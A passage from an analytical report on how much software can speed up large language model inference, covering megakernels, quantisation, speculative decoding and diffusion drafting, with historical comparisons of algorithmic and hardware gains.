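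Software has less speed left to recover when batches are very large. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *We Bought the Whole GPU*, built a megakernel to maximize Llama 70B's throughput on eight H100s. It beat SGLang by 22% on a set of 65,536 prompts. With 8,192 streams, it generated 31,516 tokens/s, which works out to roughly 55% of the chips' peak 16-bit arithmetic speed, the limit that matters most at that batch size. Letting processors take tasks from a shared queue, instead of assigning them in advance, accounted for 14% of that throughput, because some processors always run a little late. The group warns that the program is fragile research code, sensitive even to the compiler version, and has no plans to support it.

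### What the same chip gains in a few months

Most operators get their execution gains by installing updates. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks these gains with a public benchmark, introduced in *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025). It reruns popular inference engines every night on hundreds of chips and records each chip's throughput at a given serial speed.

By February 2026 the benchmark, by then renamed InferenceX, had a few months of history. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, report these changes for DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model:

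- On the B200, throughput per chip doubled at some serial speeds in about four months.
- On AMD's chips, it nearly doubled in less than two months.
- On the GB200, maximum throughput rose 20% in just over a month.
- On the older H200, it didn't change in four months.

Patel and colleagues explain the last result by saying that the H200's software was excellent from the start and already close to the theoretical peak for this job. They give no utilisation figure, but it is plausible that engineers find the large gains soon after a chip comes out and then run out of them.

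New kinds of work can reopen the gap between real systems and the hardware ceiling. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) moved the benchmark from single prompts to recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with long texts and many rounds. Within months, developers of the main inference engines had made more than 70 changes aimed at the new test.

Chip makers report larger gains. NVIDIA claims that performance on the GB200 for low-latency work improved by up to five times in four months. It credits faster kernels, direct access to other chips' memory, and setting up each kernel before the previous one ends, all of which run the same computation more efficiently.

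Other claims combine several kinds of gain. NVIDIA also says that software cut the cost of running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months, at 100 tokens/s per user. Over the same period, NVIDIA tripled throughput with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This is a work reduction, since the large model makes fewer passes. If the tripling is part of the overall saving, execution gains and everything else account for less than a factor of two.

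Changing the precision of the weights has a similar effect on comparisons. Chen's tests of Qwen on the L4 make it possible to separate the two kinds of gain:

| Program | Minimum time per token | Measured time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 51.2 ms | 62.3 ms | 82% |
| 4-bit weights, AutoAWQ with Marlin | 13.1 ms | 45.2 ms | 29% |
| 4-bit weights, ExLlamaV2 | 13.1 ms | 17.4 ms | 75% |

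ExLlamaV2 is 3.6 times faster than the 16-bit program despite its lower utilisation, and all of that gain comes from reading fewer bytes. The two 4-bit programs read about the same amount, so the 2.6-fold difference between them comes almost entirely from execution. Chen attributes this difference to the kernels, since Marlin's were tuned for an older generation of chips and ExLlamaV2's for the L4's generation.

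### Running below peak on purpose

Large services mostly run big batches because smaller ones, though they make each stream faster, produce fewer tokens per chip. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, give an example in which raising the serial speed from about 25 to 260 tokens/s cuts each chip's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens/s. The operator then needs about 30 times the chips for the same total output, in exchange for roughly ten times the speed. In early 2026 a typical commercial provider of DeepSeek R1 ran it at around 35 tokens/s per user, according to Patel and colleagues.

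Services also give up some throughput to keep people from waiting. Processing a long prompt all at once would freeze everyone else's output, so engines split it into chunks and generate tokens for other users in between. The chips must read the model's weights again for each extra chunk.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* measured the cost of this in June 2026. The test ran Qwen-2.5-32B with 16-bit weights on eight NVIDIA H20 chips, with simulated agents that sent a new request as soon as they received an answer. These are the peak output rates with no chunking and with very small chunks of 512 tokens:

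| Length of text | No chunking | 512-token chunks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 6,400 tokens/s | 5,440 tokens/s | 15% |
| 32,000 tokens | 5,820 tokens/s | 3,490 tokens/s | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 5,130 tokens/s | 2,050 tokens/s | 60% |

Small chunks are the extreme case. With 8,192-token chunks, which the study treats as normal for production, the loss at the longest length was 17%. (The paper's figure is 20.4% because it is calculated relative to the lower of the two speeds.) When requests arrived at a human pace, the loss was about 2% because the chips were idle some of the time.

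The paper's abstract cites losses of 60 to 93%, but that range comes from earlier work on stricter response-time targets, and only the most extreme of the new measurements reaches the bottom of it. The researchers' prototype, designed to run without human response-time targets, gained just 5.3% over SGLang. An AI company running agents for its own research could drop these targets immediately, without writing new kernels, but this evidence suggests that doing so would increase output by about 5 to 17%.

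### Systems built for speed

Some customers will pay for the fast end of the trade-off, and one way to serve them is to run special software on ordinary chips. TileRT, an engine that Shan and colleagues tested on InferenceX in August 2026, applies the megakernel idea to a server with eight B200s. It compiles the whole decoding process into one program that stays on the chips, and it gives the chips different jobs. In the attention layers, one chip selects the earlier tokens to attend to while the other seven do the main calculations.

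The test model was GLM-5, a mixture of experts with 744 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, TileRT ran a single stream at 494 tokens/s, while the best conventional engine at the same precision reached 136 tokens/s. With 8,000-token prompts, TileRT's speed fell to 340 tokens/s.

That is still far below the bandwidth ceiling. At this precision, GLM-5 reads about 42 gigabytes of weights per token, and the eight chips can together read 64 terabytes per second, which would allow about 1,520 tokens/s. TileRT reached 32% of this with short prompts and 22% with the longer ones. These shares assume one token per pass. If the engine predicted several tokens at a time, it used even less of the bandwidth. However, the ceiling leaves out the time the chips spend waiting for one another, which no engine can avoid completely.

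TileRT's speed comes with severe restrictions. It serves only one request at a time on each server. It also supports only a few models, because a change to a model's attention or choice of experts can invalidate much of the compiled schedule. Shan and colleagues note that GLM-5.1 was already a generation behind when they published their results. An AI that kept redesigning its own model would have to keep rebuilding the schedule.

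Groq and Cerebras build chips whose hardware avoids many of these delays. Both keep weights in memory on the chip, and on Groq's chips a compiler fixes the timing of operations in advance. NVIDIA now sells Groq's design as Groq 3 LPX. According to NVIDIA, a rack-scale system can include 256 directly linked chips and works alongside the company's Vera Rubin machines.

Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Its CS-3 has about 900,000 cores and reads its on-chip memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, about 330 times the combined bandwidth of eight B200s. But that memory holds only 44 gigabytes, so GLM-5 at 8 bits would need at least 17 wafers just for its weights, whereas it fits on the eight B200s. With bandwidth this high, waiting is likely to limit speed more than reading memory does.

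Shan and colleagues say that Cerebras serves a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server could, however good its software. For a model of that size with 8-bit weights, the bandwidth ceiling of eight B200s is about 910 tokens/s. They write that "software can approach the HBM roofline, but it cannot raise it" (HBM is the GPUs' main memory). This is true as long as the computation stays the same, but storing the weights in 4 bits would double the ceiling on the same chips.

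### The most that better execution can add

At utilisation u, execution gains can't exceed a factor of 1/u. For the single-stream systems in this section, that leaves:

| System | Measured by | Utilisation | Largest possible execution gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, H100, Qwen-2.5-7B | Chen | 27% | 3.7× |
| vLLM, H100, North Mini Code | Cohere | 39% | 2.5× |
| Megakernel, H100, North Mini Code | Cohere | 62% | 1.6× |
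| Megakernel, H100, Llama-3.2-1B | Spector and colleagues | 78% | 1.3× |
| Megakernel, B200, Llama-3.2-1B | Spector and colleagues | about 50% | about 2× |
| TileRT, eight B200s, GLM-5 | Shan and colleagues | 32% | 3.1× |

These ceilings include only the time to read data from memory, so the true room for improvement is smaller, especially on the B200s.

Large execution gains partly reflect how far below the ceiling the software started. If NVIDIA's fivefold improvement on the GB200 was purely an execution gain, the software must have started at 20% of the ceiling or less.

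Successive execution gains multiply, and their product can't exceed 1/u either. A self-improving AI that starts at 39% of its ceiling can double its speed once this way, to 78%, but not twice. Starting from 27%, it would fall just short of two doublings.

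## How much can software reduce the work behind each token?

A hardware speed limit applies to a specific computation on a specific machine, so software that changes the computation also changes the limit. For example, eight B200s can run GLM-5 at no more than about 1,520 tokens/s with 8-bit weights, but Shan and colleagues put the limit at 3,047 tokens/s with 4-bit weights.

How much time a change saves depends on which part of the work it shrinks. Take the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s again, with 8-bit weights and Erdil's delays:

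| Change | Reading weights | Waiting | Serial speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.61 ms | 4.16 ms | 148 tokens/s |
| 4-bit weights | 1.31 ms | 4.16 ms | 183 tokens/s |
| Two all-reduces per layer instead of four | 2.61 ms | 2.08 ms | 213 tokens/s |
| Three tokens per pass | 0.87 ms | 1.39 ms | 443 tokens/s |
| All three | 0.44 ms | 0.69 ms | 886 tokens/s |

Halving the bytes raises the speed by only 24%, because the chips wait as long as before. The third row is a design from Google's PaLM models, which Erdil describes. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer work side by side on the same input, so the chips need to combine their results only half as often. Getting several tokens from one pass helps most because it spreads both the reading and the waiting over more tokens. (The table treats the extra tokens as free, which they aren't.)

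### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so a small group of weights usually shares a scale factor that stretches those values to fit the group's range. The software rounds every weight to the nearest available value, which introduces small errors throughout the model.

Erdil estimated the effect for Llama 3 70B on H100s, assuming customers who value a token in proportion to the fourth power of its speed:

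| Weights | Serial speed | Cost per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 83 tokens/s | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8-bit | 99 tokens/s | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4-bit | 122 tokens/s | $0.23 | 4 |

Quantising to a quarter of the bytes makes each stream only 47% faster, but a given set of chips produces about three times as many tokens. The speed gain can be larger when quantisation lets a model fit on a single chip or server.

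Even on one chip, reading fewer bytes doesn't always save time. The fastest 4-bit program in Chen's tests of Qwen on the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token, but another, built on the bitsandbytes library, took 59.4, barely less than the 16-bit version. The slower program expands the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which probably cancels most of the saving. With the faster program, the L4 comes surprisingly close to an H100 running the 16-bit model with CUDA Graphs, which takes 11.8 milliseconds.

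The loss of quality depends on which weights the developers compress. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), a technical account from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports that storing an entire trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in 4 bits made it worse at complex reasoning, logic and programming. The experts contain most of the parameters and tolerated rounding best, so Xiaomi compressed only those. It also trained the model with the rounding in place so that the weights could adapt. The result scored about as well as the 8-bit version on the company's benchmarks.

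Smaller savings are often available elsewhere. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) describes how engineers made Ling-3.0-flash, another mixture of experts, about 10% faster just by switching two components from 32 to 16 bits. These were the router, which picks the experts, and the final layer, which scores every possible next token.

Quantisation soon reaches its limit, however good the rounding gets. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 divides the bytes by four, and going down to a single bit would only divide them by four again.

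### Reading only some of the experts

A mixture of experts reduces both the arithmetic and the weights read from memory. Ling-3.0-flash, for example, has 512 selectable experts in a layer. Each token uses eight of them, plus one expert shared by all tokens, so a single stream needs only 1/64 of the selectable experts for each token.

In a batch, each stream selects its own eight, and the chips must read every expert that any stream needs. If the selections are random and independent, Erdil's formula for the share of experts read in one pass is

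share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number used per token (64 here) and b is the batch size. For Ling this gives:

| Batch size | Experts read per pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 11.8% |
| 64 | 63.5% |
| 256 | 98.2% |

At a batch size of 256, the chips read nearly the whole model, as they would for a dense model of the same total size. Each token still passes through only a few experts, so it still needs less arithmetic. Small batches therefore gain mainly from the reduced reading, and very large ones from the reduced arithmetic. Real tokens often go to the same experts, so the amount read grows more slowly with batch size than the formula predicts.

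### Keeping less of the earlier text

With long texts, the KV cache can take more time to read than the weights. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Its cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token, so in a stream with 100,000 tokens of text, generating each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache. The weights take up 244 gigabytes at 16 bits, so with seven or more such streams at once, there is more cache to read than weights. At $2 per chip-hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million new tokens.

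Model designers have found several ways to shrink this load. Many models let groups of attention heads (parallel units that each look for different things in the text) share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 goes further with multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector per layer and stores only that. Its cache is about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's, but the attention calculation needs about four times as much arithmetic. Erdil finds that arithmetic can then become the limit from about 10,000 tokens of text. Once it does, compressing the cache further would save no time.

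Another approach is linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. Ling uses it in 35 of its 42 layers and keeps full attention in the other seven, presumably because a fixed summary can't preserve every detail of a long text. With 8,000 tokens of text, attention in those seven layers takes 0.24 milliseconds of a decoding cycle of about 5 milliseconds.

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only the entries that look relevant. Finding those entries also takes work, so the TileRT engine sets aside one of its eight chips for the search.

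All of these designs change the model itself, so developers normally have to choose them before training. Quantisation is easier to add later.

### Guessing several tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to check several tokens at once. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large target model processes them together, as it does with a prompt, in roughly the time it would take to generate one.

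Erdil gives the procedure for a model that picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities:

1. The draft model picks γ tokens in a row. For each one, the software records the probability q that the draft model gave it.
2. The target model processes all of them in one pass, which gives its own probability p for each.
3. The software goes through the tokens in order and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q).
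4. At the first rejection, it throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from a corrected distribution, proportional to max(0, p − q) over all possible tokens.

If the software accepts the whole draft, it takes one extra token from the target model, which has already calculated the probabilities for the next position.

The output follows exactly the distribution the target model would have produced alone. Suppose the target model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so "cat" comes out 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "dog" the other 20% of the time, and the software always accepts it. In the 20% of cases where the software rejects "cat", it draws from the corrected distribution, which contains only "dog",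 so "dog" comes out 40% of the time in total.

The same reasoning works for any number of tokens. A token gets through the check with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). The replacements add max(0, p − q), bringing the total to p. If the target model instead always takes its most probable token, the software accepts a guess only if it matches that token (*DynaDFlash*, 2026).

So in theory, speculative decoding does not reduce output quality. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that real outputs sometimes differ with and without it. But outputs also differed without it when only the batch size changed, with the average answer length ranging from 674 to 737 tokens. Chips round sums slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and a tiny difference can change a token and everything after it.

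### How many tokens does a pass yield?

Suppose the software accepts each guess with probability α, regardless of the others. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on up to the last guess:

tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

At 80% acceptance, this can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, however long the draft. Drafting also takes time. If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, the formula in *SpecForge* (2026) is

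speed-up = tokens per pass / (1 + γc)

Liu and colleagues measured c at about 12.5% for Llama 3 70B with a 1-billion-parameter draft model. They estimated 37.5% for Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. At 80% acceptance, the formula gives:

| Guesses | Tokens per pass | Speed-up at c = 12.5% | Speed-up at c = 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.60× | 1.31× |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.15× | 1.39× |
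| 5 | 3.69 | 2.27× | 1.28× |
| 8 | 4.33 | 2.16× | 1.08× |
| 15 | 4.86 | 1.69× | 0.73× |

The theoretical fivefold gain falls to slightly more than twofold with the faster draft model. With the slower draft model, making 15 guesses leaves the system slower than making none.

Erdil also assumed 80% acceptance, with Llama 3 8B drafting for larger Llama models. The paper's text gives a speed gain of 66% for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. However, its table of the best set-ups shows the 70B model going from 69 to 95 tokens/s, a gain of only 38%, at almost the same cost. The 405B model goes from 35 to 71 tokens/s, in line with the text. It gains more because the 8B draft model needs little compute relative to a 405B model. Erdil's formula leaves out the extra token after a fully accepted draft, so these estimates are slightly low.

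### Where the guessing stops paying

Liu and colleagues measured the gains in vLLM on H100s. One method they tested, EAGLE, adds a small drafting layer that uses the target model's intermediate results. On school mathematics problems, it made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times faster at a batch size of 1 but only 1.21 times faster at 128. A large batch keeps the arithmetic units busy, so checking a guess that is then rejected takes time from another stream.

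The draft can be a tree of alternatives instead of one continuation, and the software keeps the longest correct branch. With Qwen3-8B, a tree of 21 guesses raised the speed-up for a single stream from 1.65 to 1.85 times, but by a batch size of 64 it made every task slower than ordinary decoding.

A mixture of experts may lose some of the gain even with a single stream. The speed-up formula assumes that a pass over several tokens takes no longer than a pass over one, but each token uses its own set of experts. By Erdil's formula, checking eight tokens in Ling could require reading about 12% of the experts instead of 1.6%.

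Some models come with their own drafting layers. In multi-token prediction, developers train these layers together with the main model, so operators don't need a separate draft model. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.8 times for one such model, GLM-4.5-Air, on difficult science questions. The released version has only one drafting layer, so the software has to reuse it for each further token. The acceptance rate fell from 92% for the first guess to 68% for the second and 38% for the third.

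The speedup also depends on the text. When a model edits code, much of the output already exists in the prompt, and copying matching phrases can beat a trained draft model. Liu and colleagues calculated that choosing perfectly between copying and EAGLE at every step, with no wasted guesses, could reach 4.9 times the ordinary speed. No real system can choose perfectly, so this is an upper bound for those two methods. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025) proved a more general limit in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*. Under simplifying assumptions, tokens per pass grow only with the logarithm of the number of guesses checked, and less predictable text yields fewer tokens per pass.

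### Writing a whole block at once

Diffusion models avoid generating one token at a time by filling in a block of blanks at once and then revising it. If a block of 16 tokens takes four passes in total, the model averages a quarter of a pass per token, but if it takes 16, the model saves no passes.

Tokens chosen at the same time can't be based on one another, so a model choosing between "New York" and "Los Angeles" might fill two blanks with "New Angeles". More rounds can correct such mistakes but take time. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) reports that open diffusion models still generally perform worse than ordinary ones and often need so many rounds that they lose much of their speed advantage.

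DFlash gets around this by using a diffusion model only for the draft. An ordinary draft model produces its guesses one after another, so longer drafts take longer. DFlash fills in 15 blanks in one pass, and the target model then checks them as usual. Mistakes in the draft slow generation but don't reach the output.

The draft model has just five layers and relies heavily on the target model. As the target model processes text, its intermediate results contain hints about later tokens, and DFlash feeds these results into every layer of the draft model. Without them, a similar five-layer model achieved speed-ups of only about two to three times.

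With them, DFlash made Qwen3-8B up to 6.1 times faster for a single stream, while EAGLE-3, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, made it at most 2.2 times faster. The best result came from a set of mathematics problems, where DFlash averaged 7.87 tokens per pass. That requires an acceptance rate of nearly 90%, so the fivefold limit at 80% doesn't apply. On the same problems, the speed-up fell to 4.8 times when the model picked tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one.

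As drafting gets faster, checking takes up most of the time. *DScale* (2026) reports that when DFlash served 16 streams on an A100, checking took 83% of the chip's working time and drafting took 11%. Even an instant draft model would save little in that setup.

### A trillion parameters at 1,000 tokens per second

In June 2026 Xiaomi combined several of these methods and ran MiMo-V2.5-Pro, its trillion-parameter model, at more than 1,000 tokens/s on one server with eight standard GPUs. It offered the service to selected users for two weeks, at three times the normal price and about ten times the normal speed.

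Three things produced the speed. The 4-bit experts cut the bytes per pass. A version of DFlash drafted tokens in short blocks of eight to limit the work of checking them, and its draft model used only recent text, so drafting did not slow down as the text grew. The TileRT engine removed most of the pauses between operations.

According to TileRT's *Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model*, better execution roughly accounts for large models' rise from dozens of tokens per second to hundreds, but passing 1,000 also required changes to the model. This fits the 494 tokens/s that TileRT reached with GLM-5 without 4-bit weights.

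The speed depends on what the model is writing. Xiaomi reports these averages for the number of tokens per pass:

| Kind of text | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|
| Programming | 6.30 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 5.56 |
| Agent tasks | 4.29 |

If 1,000 tokens/s refers to programming, the system completes about 160 cycles of drafting and checking per second. At the same number of cycles per second, agent tasks would run at about 680 tokens/s. Xiaomi says acceptance of drafted tokens is still rather low in general conversation, where the next words are harder to guess. An AI doing research would probably speed up most on routine code and least on steps that required something unexpected.

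Other teams reached similar speeds with smaller models. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) reports 580 tokens/s for a model with 397 billion parameters. LMSYS ran Ling at 1,120 tokens/s on four Blackwell GPUs, and its records make it possible to separate the gains:

| Stage | Tokens per pass | Time per cycle | Serial speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.14 | 10.5 ms | 288 tokens/s |
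| After tuning | 3.25 | 5.0 ms | 606 tokens/s |
| With a better drafting method | 9.95 | 7.8 ms | 1,120 tokens/s |

The first doubling in speed came mostly from faster execution, since the number of tokens per pass hardly changed. The better drafting method then tripled the tokens per pass, but each cycle took over 50% longer, so the speed less than doubled. The test used random synthetic prompts, and LMSYS warns that the figure of 9.95 is specific to that test and isn't a general property of the model.

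Xiaomi's result is far above some of the ceilings published in 2025. Erdil's highest speed for DeepSeek-V3, a smaller mixture of experts, was 215 tokens/s on 14 H100s, including the gain from speculative decoding. But Erdil assumed 8-bit weights, 80% acceptance, long delays between chips and a draft model that wrote its guesses one at a time. Xiaomi and TileRT improved on most of these assumptions. Xiaomi doesn't name the GPU, so they may also have used faster chips, and software may not account for the whole fivefold difference.

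A more direct comparison is with the *LIMINAL* group's later estimate that DeepSeek-V3 can reach at most 522 tokens/s on eight chips with one token per pass, or 522 passes per second. Xiaomi's system produces about twice as many tokens per second, but if it makes around 160 passes per second, it runs the large model at less than a third of the estimated maximum pass rate.

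## Did past gains in computing come more from software or from hardware?

In the fields where researchers have compared the two, software has usually contributed about as much as hardware. These fields mostly involve heavily studied problems with commercial value, though, and the broadest survey of algorithms found that nearly half had hardly improved. In some studies, "software gains" means that the same calculation runs faster, and in others it means that the problem needs less calculation.

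### One multiplication, 53,000 times faster

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that chips could not keep getting faster by shrinking, so programmers would have to make up the difference. In one example, they rewrote a short program that multiplies two matrices, improving it step by step on the same computer. Mytton reports in *Paper notes* that moving from Python to C, a language much closer to the machine, made the program 47 times faster. The final version was 62,806 times faster than the first.

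One of the paper's authors, Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, breaks down a very similar series of programs, for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns:

| Program | Time | Gain over previous program | Share of peak arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 s | 6.5× | 0.09% |
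| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 s | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| All processor cores in parallel | 3.0 s | 18× | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.3 s | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 s | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Every version does the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, so the whole 53,000-fold speed-up is an execution gain. For example, reordering the loops lets the processor read numbers in the order they are stored in memory, and vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

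The last program can get at most 2.4 times faster on that computer. Its speed has already doubled nearly 16 times, and there is room for about 1.3 more doublings. This limit would be hard to predict from the speed-ups alone, since the biggest came only three steps before the end. Intel's own library for the task took 0.41 seconds, or about 0.30 seconds (roughly 54% of peak) when a program called it repeatedly.

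New hardware can reopen the gap between a program's actual speed and the machine's peak speed. Schardl's newer machine has 5.4 times the peak speed of the old one, yet the compiler's best version of the program took slightly longer on it. That version ran in 0.82 seconds and used under 4% of the peak. The new chips can process eight numbers per instruction, but they lower their clock speed when they do, so compilers tend to avoid these instructions. Forcing the compiler to use them gained only about 7%. Rewriting the innermost part of the program by hand made it 16 times faster and brought it to 58% of peak.

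After that, improvements started to interfere with each other. Schardl tried a variant that fetched numbers from the nearest cache about half as often, but it ran about 20% slower. It had to rearrange numbers inside the processor, and the instructions for doing so needed some of the same circuits as the arithmetic.

An AI that improves its own software on fixed chips can't gain speed by adapting that software to new hardware, although a new model design can create similar room for improvement. Its software also starts much closer to the hardware limit than the Python program did. In Cohere's single-stream test, vLLM could have become at most about 2.5 times faster.

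Ordinary software can often be sped up far more. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* describes how programmers save time by adapting general tools to specific jobs. If each adaptation is 80% as efficient as custom code, twenty layers make a program almost 90 times slower than it could be. An AI company's data-processing and testing tools may well contain this kind of waste. Its inference code is less likely to, because companies spend so much on the chips that even small savings pay for the engineering.

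### New solvers on old computers

For harder problems, programmers can also look for ways to do less calculation. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared this kind of progress with hardware by swapping the two. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies it. They ran three old solvers and three recent ones on a 1999 PC and on a 2019 machine, with 200 problems and a limit of 15 minutes for each. The solvers in each group solved, on average:

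| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old PC did slightly better than old software on the new machine. If one takes the fastest solver in each group for each problem, the two combinations tie at 124.

Software and hardware also reinforced each other. The newer computer helped the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. One old solver, Grasp, barely benefited, going from 73 problems to 76 on a machine two decades newer. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, was the best of the six solvers on the new machine but the worst of the three recent ones on the old PC. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

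The choice of problems favored software. Most came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, years after the old solvers appeared, and developers had widely used the set to tune newer solvers. The choice also put hardware at a disadvantage, because the researchers left out very large recent problems that the old PC could not run. They excluded solvers that use several processor cores as well, so the comparison missed much of what a 2019 machine can do.

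Hardware contributed more than software in a side test that used solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. He had implemented several generations of algorithms in a uniform style, without optimizing for particular machines. An early method with preprocessing solved 45 problems on the 2019 machine, while the method that replaced it solved only 31 on the 1999 PC.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured the speedup of solvers that companies use for planning. A count of solved problems doesn't measure this. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest way to ship goods, when costs and limits are simple sums. Mixed-integer programming adds the condition that some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. This makes the problem much harder, and the solver usually has to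 search through a tree of possibilities.

Researchers estimated the hardware gain by running the same old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster. They then compared old and new solvers on the modern machine, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. The new software was on average about nine times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming. For mixed-integer programming, hardware and software together gave a speedup of about 1,000 times, and software contributed more than hardware.

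Most of the gain in mixed-integer programming came from solvers doing less work. On a problem called bell5, the new solver examined 915 branches of the search tree, compared with 687,056 for the old one.

The 50-fold average covers only the 105 of 339 problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. In the newest test set, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even with 24 hours on the modern machine, while the new ones typically needed under two minutes. Koch and colleagues show that the average speed-up over all the problems could range from 37-fold to more than 8,000-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failing. They sensibly report the speed-up and the newly solvable problems separately.

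Some of the 50-fold gain credited to software needed both new code and new hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old mixed-integer solvers used only one. Solver companies had also tuned their products on the test problems.

Progress in linear programming seems to have slowed. Koch and colleagues cite work by the solver developer Robert Bixby that found a thousandfold gain from algorithms and another from hardware between 1987 and 2001. The ninefold gain over the next two decades is much smaller, though the two studies used different methods and problems. Older figures also call for some caution. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed a benchmark in which solvers beat Moore's law for 21 years, and had an incentive to find large gains.

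Mixed-integer solvers were still improving with every release in 2022, although Koch and colleagues say each new idea helps a smaller share of problems. The field has also become easier to enter. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, some solvers from companies that joined after 2018 already rank among the top performers.

### Nearly half of all algorithms hardly improved

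*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) made a wider comparison, covering SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring of large numbers, mixed-integer programming and some forms of machine learning. It defined software gains as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. These gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, and they mostly came in small steps that added up to a fairly smooth curve.

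The six domains are a small, non-random sample. AI Impacts, a research group that summarises the report, notes that mixed-integer programming drew attention because its performance had improved so much. Other optimisation problems improved less consistently.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of all the known methods for one problem. For each new method they calculated how many fewer operations it needs in the worst case for a problem of the same size:

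improvement = operations needed by the old method / operations needed by the new method

No computer is involved. The only comparison with hardware is with the growth in processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

The size of the problem, n, makes a great difference. Suppose an old method needs n steps to find the closest match in a list and a new one needs about log n. With 100 items, the new method is about 15 times faster. With 100 million, it is nearly four million times faster. The results for 110 families show the same effect:

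| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion elements. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Some of these may already have the best possible algorithm, and others may have received little attention. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% per year. These gains usually came from replacing a method whose running time grows exponentially with one that is practical for large inputs, and no realistic amount of new hardware could have matched them.

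Individual algorithms also improve in jumps, with long gaps between them. One problem in the survey is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977 the known method needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 three further methods had brought this down to n, a trillionfold gain for a list of a million numbers, and there has been no improvement of this kind since. Across the survey, an algorithm family whose best method needs n³ steps has had only about a 1.6% chance per year of moving to n². Grace's smoother curves probably reflect averaging over many problems and techniques.

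Sherry and Thompson count a software gain only if it reduces the number of operations needed in the worst case. They exclude gains from running the same operations in parallel, so the 53,000-fold speed-up in matrix multiplication would count as zero. They also exclude approximate methods and moves from one exponential method to another. Much of the solvers' progress would also be missing, because it comes from handling typical problems better without improving the worst case.

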